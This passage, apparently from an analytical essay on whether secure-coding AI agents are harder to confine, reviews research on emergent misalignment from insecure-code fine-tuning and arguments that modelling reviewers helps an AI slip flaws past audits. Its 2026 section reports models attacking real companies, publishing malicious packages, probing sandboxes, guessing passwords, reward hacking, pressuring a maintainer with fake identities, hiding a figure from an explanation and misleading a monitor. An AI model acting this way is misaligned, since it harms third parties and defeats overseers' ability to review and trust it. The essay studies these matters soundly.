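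After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. About 20 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. They included praise for Nazi ideology, blatantly illegal advice and the claim that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent.

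The 20 percent figure is high partly because the researchers picked questions that produced interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

### The same code for a security class

The researchers also trained three kinds of model for comparison. One was trained on secure replies to the same requests, and another was trained to comply with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but its users had asked for the flaws, for example to show them to students in a security class. None of the three became misaligned in the way the original insecure-code models did.

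The class examples are the decisive control because the code is identical. If learning to write vulnerabilities were enough to cause the effect, a model trained on them should have shown it too. That model still writes insecure code about as often as the first model, according to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). The difference is what the code implies about its author. A programmer who gives a teacher the flawed examples she asked for is being helpful, while one who slips the same flaws into a customer's program is careless or hostile. Carelessness is a poor explanation when all 6,000 replies are flawed.

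Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intention caused the effect. On this account, the training made the model more likely to answer as someone who would deliberately give a user insecure code, and who would probably give bad advice about other things too. Nothing in the examples labelled the code as harmful, so the model must already have connected the vulnerability with an attitude towards the person receiving the code.

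The control removes both harm and concealment, though, because the assistant gives the user a flaw she asked for and knows about. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests of GPT-4o, the largest change was in deception, which is weak evidence that concealment matters. Training a model to add unrequested flaws and then point them out would help separate the effects of harm and concealment.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later repeated the control with GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment*. The model trained on class examples again gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. But when the researchers added a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, while a model trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o reached only 0.3 percent with the note. In GPT-4.1, the innocent reason removed most of the effect, but some of what remained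 depended on the setting in which the model had seen the flaws.

The class version did not reduce misalignment in a much smaller model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on ordinary insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the class version. A small difference in the expected direction appeared only in a measurement of the first training step. The case that intentions matter therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's larger models.

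Even there, the intention is the coder's own and is directed at the person who asked for the code. The examples don't describe a thief, his aims or his means, and the researchers didn't test whether the models became better or worse at predicting attackers. The result therefore shows how far the effects of training on code can spread, but it is no evidence for P3, the premise that a competent secure coder must model attackers.

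### A bad character

Perhaps vulnerabilities have no special role, and training on any bad behaviour brings out a generally bad character. Models have become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and even lists of numbers, such as 666, written by a model told to be evil. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, from law to car maintenance. All eight caused more misalignment than insecure code did, although the researchers attributed this to how they produced the data.

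The researchers also looked for the bad character in the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder to break that activity down into 2.1 million features, picked out those that became more active after the harmful training, and turned them up or down to see which ones changed the model's behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features with strong effects respond to sarcasm.

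Wang and colleagues think a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it is first trained on. Making a bad character more likely helps the model predict flawed code, but it also brings out the character's other habits. A change confined to code would also fit the examples, but *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises an argument that the broad change is more stable and fits them better.

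This explanation is compatible with the one about intentions. Insecure code can bring out a bad character only if the model associates giving such code to unsuspecting users with bad people. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result without any training. Harmful answers in a prompt made some models misbehave more broadly when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue, but not when it presented them as evidence to consult. But the persona explanation gives security no special role, since bad advice about cars brings out the bad character just as well.

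A single bad character is probably too simple an explanation, however. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the directions in which different training sets shifted a model's internal activity. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the directions for medical and financial advice scored 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse. Wang and colleagues had found that insecure code left the most unusual pattern. Their models trained on code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

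Li and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that the effect is strongest on questions that resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each question was from the training examples inside the model. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Distance predicts where the effect will appear, but it can't explain why the answers turn harmful. The secure-code control used the same requests as the insecure-code training, so each question was equally far from both, yet only the insecure replies caused the effect.

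*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that narrow training wears away the good behaviour developers have trained into a model. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a model that had never been trained in good behaviour, and Wang and colleagues produced it in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests.

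Training a model only to make code work can have side effects too. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often, though they did not become broadly misaligned.

### Which models change

The effect varies widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with no more than 70 billion parameters. After training on insecure code, the models' average rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions was 0.00. On a broader test, however, their score for discriminatory answers moved 18 percent of the way to the worst possible score.

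The two newest models in that study changed least across all 13 training sets. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, but Domingues and colleagues point out that their training method adjusts a smaller part of this model than of the others. However, Costa and Vicente (2026) report in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that another newer model, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, fell from 88.8 to 53.5 on a 100-point alignment scale after training on insecure code. The newest commercial model in any of these experiments is GPT-4.1, from 2025, so the experiments don't establish how today's strongest models would react.

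These experiments also used far more insecure code than a developer is likely to include in training data by accident. When Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure examples, even a mix that was 75 percent insecure caused only mild misalignment. The coding agents that left passwords in reports when nobody mentioned security were not necessarily misaligned, since a model can write insecure code out of habit.

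### Undoing the effect

The misalignment seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the share to 0.5 percent, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code.

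Some of these fixes may only hide the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but when they asked for answers as Python code, 22.3 percent were misaligned. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked much better, with 0.41 percent of the Python answers misaligned.

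Quick cures for misalignment can also depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a model misaligned by training it on bad financial advice, then seemed to cure it with 40 good examples. A second round of bad advice didn't bring the misalignment back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the lengths matched, the model could become misaligned again.

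Developers could instead stop training early, before misalignment appears. Whether this works may depend on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early could preserve at least 90 percent of the intended skill in five of the seven runs with misalignment. Betley and colleagues doubted that it would work, because the skill and the misalignment developed too closely together in their model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

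*Inoculation prompting* resembles the security class. During training, the developer adds an instruction that explains the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and later removes it. The insecure code is then only weak evidence of how the model should behave without the instruction. The method greatly reduces misalignment on the plain questions, which fits the account based on intentions. But Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions, such as one to be "maximally truth-seeking", could bring some of the misalignment back.

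### Does secure code improve conduct elsewhere?

If insecure code makes a model behave worse towards people, secure code might make it behave better. In the closest test of this, Costa and Vicente trained four models on the secure and insecure code from the original study. The table shows average alignment scores out of 100 on the eight questions.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
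|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code helped GPT-4o slightly, made no real difference to GPT-4.1 and made both Qwen models worse. The researchers trained the GPT and Qwen models with different methods, which may explain why the results varied. Schreiber and Goldstein also note that training on secure code causes some deterioration, as any narrow training can.

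Secure code probably brought so little improvement for two reasons. The scores were already high, so they had little room to rise. Secure code is also what a helpful assistant would be expected to write, so training on it does little to change the model's character. Training on secure code did improve the conduct of the GPT-4o model that insecure code had misaligned, but so did training on correct health advice. A better test would start with models that behave moderately badly and compare the effects of secure code with those of equally good code unrelated to security.

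Training a model to write more secure code doesn't guarantee that it will behave better towards third parties either. *PurpCode* (2025) presents a method of training models to write secure code and compares it with a rival method, ProSec. The model trained with ProSec wrote more secure code than before, but it gave significantly more help with malicious requests about cyberattacks than the other models in the comparison. A developer who wants a model to protect its users' programs and refuse to attack other people's should probably train and test it for both.

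## Whether a model of attackers makes a coding system less confined

Premises P1 to P3 say that a competent secure coder must model attackers. The rest of the argument is about what such a model does to an AI system that has one:

- P4: A model of attackers is a model of strategic humans.
- P5: An AI system with a model of strategic humans is less confined than one without.

If all five premises are true, an AI system that writes secure code is inherently harder to confine to programming than one that only makes code work. If P3 is true only in its weakest reading, the conclusion applies to whoever writes the library or the specification, but not to a coder that only uses them.

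### Four kinds of confinement

Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to write its password reset. One can ask four things about how confined the agent is:

- Knowledge: how much does it have to know about anything besides programming?
- Objectives: does it try to bring about anything besides a program with certain properties?
- Actions: which files, accounts and networks can it change or contact?
- Transferable skills: what else could the agent, or somebody who controls it, do with its abilities?

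The answers can differ. An agent on a computer with no network connection might know everything about thieves and be unable to contact one.

The question is easiest to settle for actions, because whoever sets up the agent decides which passwords and connections it gets, and a model of attackers adds none. But security work can be a reason to grant more access, since an agent that tests a program against attacks needs tools and somewhere to run them.

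The question of transferable skills is nearly as easy, at least for attacks on software. As Claude Opus 5 showed, a system that only makes code work may also be a capable attacker. A model of attackers could still add skill with people, such as knowing what to say to a help-desk clerk. P5 therefore depends mostly on the system's knowledge and objectives, and on whether knowing about people leads it to act on them.

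### Auditing a system that knows its auditors

The best-known argument for P5 is Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), which gives several reasons to be careful with AI systems that model what people want or how they think. It is about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but two of its reasons also apply to a coding agent.

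The first is about audits. In Kumar and Garrabrant's example, an AI system designs public transport for a new city. Its operators test it on invented city data, and it produces designs that look good and have supporting arguments. If the system knows about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system had no way to aim for looking good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, the design may look good because it suits the people checking it. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject, so that a higher score reveals less about what the student knows.

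The same thing could happen in code review. Suppose two agents each submit 100 changes to the shop's program, 10 of each agent's changes contain a vulnerability, and the reviewer accepts every sound change. If the first agent's vulnerabilities are in random places, she might catch 8 of them, so about 2 percent of the 92 changes she accepts are flawed. If the second agent's are mostly where reviewers seldom look, she might catch only 2, so about 8 percent of the 98 changes she accepts are flawed. The second agent looks better to her because she rejects fewer of its changes, but it leaves four times as many vulnerabilities in the program.

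A model of attackers could help an agent get flawed code past reviewers. Attackers and reviewers both read code to find mistakes, so an agent that can predict which flaws attackers notice can probably also predict which ones reviewers miss.

The agent would also need a reason to use that knowledge, and training could provide one. Training that rewards changes for passing review rewards flaws that reviewers miss as well as sound code. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that this can happen without any model of people. Developers who repair the system each time they reject a bad design will stop when its designs look good, which favours designs that fool them. But that pressure acts only when the developers revise the system, while a system that models its reviewers can tailor every output to them.

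Their second reason is that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". Design space is the set of all possible systems, with similar ones close together. To manipulate people, a system has to predict which mistakes they will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react. A system that already makes such predictions could become manipulative if its developers made a fairly small error. The same error in a system that knows nothing about people would more likely produce useless output.

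Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider these arguments decisive, and they offered no way to measure how close two designs are. The experiments on emergent misalignment support the arguments a little, because a small amount of training on insecure code changed how some models treated people. But all of those models had already learned about people from human text, so the experiments can't show whether a model without that knowledge would have been safer.

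### Telling one kind of thinking from another

Garrabrant later changed his main reason. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation between him and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind. By then Garrabrant was less concerned that a system would slip from modelling people into manipulating them, and more concerned about whether people inspecting its reasoning could tell which it was doing. He thought they might learn to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he had almost no hope that they could distinguish honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. He therefore thought it would be safer to forbid all thinking about people, because overseers could enforce that rule.

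This version of P5 fits secure coding well. If an agent only has to make code work, a monitor could raise an alarm whenever it reasons about escaping somebody's notice. But an agent that protects a login page has to reason about that constantly, for example by considering that a thief may spread his password guesses over many addresses so that nobody sees a pattern. The alarm would go off all day, and the shop would switch it off. Even if the agent had no bad aims, the shop would have lost a simple way of checking it.

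Shah agreed that overseeing a system is harder when its work is close to manipulation, but he was more optimistic that overseers could manage it. He also thought that modelling people is a matter of degree and depends mainly on the task. Developers can reward a system for its results alone or also for how it reached them, and feedback on its reasoning teaches it about the people giving the feedback. Using made-up figures, Shah guessed that such feedback would increase what a physics system learns about people tenfold, but would increase what a sales system learns by only about 1 percent, because selling already requires so much of that knowledge.

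Secure coding tasks vary widely in how much they require a model of people. Checking that a program accesses only its own memory requires almost as little as physics does, while protecting a help desk from persuasive callers requires almost as much as sales.

The two also disagreed about the drawbacks of banning human models. Shah's main objection was that a ban rules out much of the human oversight that could make a system safer, because a system learns about its overseers from their corrections. Both thought a powerful AI system without human models was unlikely to work out. Garrabrant wanted people to investigate it anyway because he was pessimistic about the alternatives, while Shah would have put the effort into better oversight.

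### Is an attacker a person?

P4 is false for the simplest adversary model. A coder who ensures that no request can read outside the list of 100 prices assumes that an attacker may send anything. This assumed attacker has no habits and overlooks nothing, so a model of him contains no information about what people overlook. An agent that has only this model therefore can't use it to get a flaw past a reviewer.

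Strategy doesn't require a person either. Garrabrant gave the example of a program that plays the board game Go and can learn entirely by playing against itself. It chooses each move on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply, and it becomes stronger than any human without learning anything about human players. The attacker in the cryptographers' guessing game is similar, since it stands for every efficient algorithm.

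The rational adversary is a harder case. It has goals and weighs gains against losses, but it could be a thief, a company or another program. An audience member asked Garrabrant and Shah about reasoning that concerns agents in general rather than humans in particular. A system might work out how to defeat whoever controls it without knowing that the controller is human. Garrabrant found such reasoning worrying, though less so than reasoning about humans, and Shah thought that anyone who bans human models should probably ban it too. Replacing "strategic humans" with "strategic agents" could therefore save part of P4. But P5 would be weaker, because an agent that knows how a thief weighs gains against losses still knows very little about which lines a tired reviewer will skip.

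As stated, P4 is true only for the behavioural adversary, whom designers model as a real person with limited attention. Few coding tasks need that model.

### Predicting people without steering them

P5 also has a gap, because an agent can represent somebody's behaviour without trying to change it. For example, a coder who knows that thieves try stolen passwords on other sites can respond by changing only the program, so that it rejects passwords that appear on published lists.

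Kumar and Garrabrant could reply that predicting people is the difficult part of manipulating them, so an agent that can predict people is close to being able to manipulate them. This is a fair point about skills but a weaker one about objectives, since an agent with that knowledge still needs an aim to use it for.

The other objection to P5 is that the system it uses for comparison, one that only makes code work, also needs a model of people. If the shop's manager asks for a reset page that is "less annoying", the agent has to work out what annoys customers. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to specify a useful task without modelling people, and that even a puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. They also expected an AI trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Today's coding agents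 are language models, so they have learned from a vast amount of human writing whether or not they are asked to consider security.

The release documents for Claude Opus 5 give an example of what this can lead to. The model was answering a multiple-choice accounting question. It calculated 3,300, which was not among the options, so it guessed that the answer key said 3,600. It then left one of the totals out of its explanation because that figure would have exposed the inconsistency. The task involved no attacker, yet the model predicted what a reader would notice and hid it. Fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs Anthropic monitored were at least this misleading about how the model had reached its answer.

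All the coding agents a company can choose from therefore model people, though to different degrees. Training an agent on attackers' habits might still make a difference. To find out, a developer could train two copies of the same agent, only one of them on detailed accounts of how attackers behave, and test which better predicts the flaws that human reviewers miss.

### Systems kept from modelling people

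Some researchers have proposed building AI systems that really would lack such models. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one called "STEM AI". Its developers would train it only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure it was not modelling people. Hubinger judges each proposal partly by whether the resulting system could do the work people want advanced AI for.

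Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" is less strict. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. According to Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, a behaviorist genie may model minds, but in no more detail than a list of approved models allows. It could still be extremely good with physical objects and technology.

Either system could do a good deal of secure coding. Some tasks require no thought about people, such as proving that a program never writes outside its memory or checking a protocol against an attacker with a fixed list of powers. The genie's approved list could also include an entry such as "an outsider who can submit any web address and read whatever comes back". That entry describes the outsider's abilities without modelling his mind, and it would be enough to reveal the flaw in the link preview. The genie would be little use for the help desk, where the risk depends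 on how clerks respond to a sad story.

Enforcing the restriction would be difficult. Arbital's list of requirements includes a reliable way to detect whenever the AI is modelling a human, even indirectly through something that humans affect. People write source code, including its names and comments, so a coding agent could be modelling humans indirectly through almost anything it reads. A system trained without human text also couldn't read the manager's request. Somebody would first have to turn the request into an exact specification, and if another AI did that, it would need a model of people.

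A reader's comment below the Arbital page makes the further objection that hardly anyone would accept such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. This seems right for commercial coding agents. The comment also argues that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble in another way. This is less convincing as a reason to do nothing, since a company that suspects a hidden fault may still want to limit the damage. But it suggests that keeping an agent ignorant of its reviewers is a poor substitute for an agent that wouldn't deceive them.

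### A parser and a set of decoys

Two security jobs at the shop show how much depends on the task.

In the first case, customers can upload photos, and an agent writes the parser, the part of the program that reads an uploaded file and works out its structure. The agent also proves that no file under 64 MB can make the parser access memory outside its own area. In the second case, thieves have been emptying gift cards, and an agent runs decoy accounts with tempting balances that nobody can spend. It watches how thieves react and changes the decoys to keep them busy.

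| | Parser proved safe | Defence with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The file format, the programming language and the machine | What thieves want, what convinces them and what makes them suspicious |
| Objectives | A property of the program | Thieves spending their time on worthless accounts |
| Actions | The parser's source files | Accounts on the live site |
| Transferable skills | Finding memory errors in other programs | Deceiving people, including customers |

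The parser's author needs to know less about people than somebody who writes an ordinary parser, who might ask what kinds of photo customers usually upload. The audit is also about as independent as an audit can be, because a proof checker follows fixed rules and an agent can't persuade it with a good explanation. Kumar and Garrabrant list systems with clear formal specifications as one approach that doesn't rely on human models. A person still has to check the statement that the agent proved.

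The decoy agent succeeds only if people hold false beliefs and act on them. It is also hard to audit, because thieves can waste more hours, and a larger share of their time, on decoys while also spending more hours attacking real accounts. Suppose 100 thieves each spend four hours a month on decoys and six on real accounts, for totals of 400 and 600 hours. The agent then makes the decoys so attractive that word spreads and 200 thieves come, each of whom spends five hours on decoys and five on real accounts. The time spent on decoys rises to 1,000 hours, and its share of the total rises from 40 to 50 percent, but the time spent attacking real accounts also rises to 1,000 hours.

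Only the decoy agent works by steering people, since its decoys fail if the thieves ignore them. An unbreakable parser may send attackers elsewhere, but it would be just as safe if they stayed and kept trying.

Some defences steer people without deceiving them. In the game with two servers, the shop chose how often to watch each one by working out how the thief would respond. Coding work that involves no attacker can also steer people. A manager might ask a coding agent for a checkout page that persuades more customers to buy the extended warranty. The goal of that job is to change what people do, so in this respect the agent that writes the page is less confined than the one that writes the parser.

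### What happened in 2026

In 2026, AI models went beyond the limits of their tasks in several security tests. These incidents do not confirm P5, because a model of attackers is only one possible cause. The AI models may instead have had too much access, or disregarded limits they could have recognised.

Internet access played a part in all four cases that Anthropic investigated. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company and find a piece of secret information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three of the cases in July,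 and Anthropic at first regarded them as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by explaining away evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly.

#### Evidence that the models disregarded limits

Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. At one point in the Mythos 5 case, clearer signs that the internet was real made the model write that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. An explicit statement that the target was a live system on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there, but in 22 percent of replays it then looked for a simulated system to use instead.

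Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated the attack as allowed by the test. It continued to contact the company's systems in 69 percent of unchanged replays. A notice on those systems forbidding access reduced this to 23 percent, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. These models could follow a plainly stated limit, but none of the original instructions had said which systems were off limits, and the models were bad at working that out.

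The same problem appeared in ordinary programming. Anthropic gave eight models tasks in software engineering, data work and system administration that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. These are the shares of runs in which four of the models tried to get out:

| Model | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% |
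| Claude Opus 5 | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of the eight models, and it never tried to break out. If knowledge of attacks made models break out, it should have been among the worst. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact ranking, because another AI system ran the simulations and its methods affect the results.

Anthropic suspects that the main cause is reward hacking, in which a model learns from faulty training tasks that it can earn credit by breaking the rules. A separate test supports this. It simulated a real attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of the eight Claude models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit faulty tasks did so in 38 percent of runs.

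Disregard for limits also explains the best-known incident with Opus 5. During an evaluation, an unfinished version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service. It treated this as an obstacle to get around, guessing common passwords and eventually finding another way in that somebody had left open. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare. All the model needed to know about people was that many of them choose common passwords, which every programmer knows.

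#### Evidence that a model used its knowledge of people

One incident did involve a detailed model of people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security test in July. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them into approving the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

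This is very close to what Kumar and Garrabrant feared, since the agent used what it knew about a reviewer to get bad code accepted, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. But access and unclear limits also contributed. The instructions did not forbid deception, and in some runs they wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. AISI notes that this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

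The incident is weaker evidence about secure coding, which uses a model of attackers for defence, because the agent was using a model of a defender to attack. Mythos 5 could also have learned how to put pressure on people from the human text in its training data, which would have been there even if its developers had wanted it only to make code work.

#### A monitor that believed the model

The Mythos 5 case also shows that an audit can lose its independence without any deliberate deception. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the record of the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as a simulation. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. They found no sign that the model had tried to hide what it was doing.

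But hiding a model's reasoning from the monitor isn't a general remedy. In another of the four incidents, an internal research model broke into a stranger's system and eventually wrote that it had reached a real company. The monitor caught this only because of what the model had written, and flagged nothing when given the actions alone.
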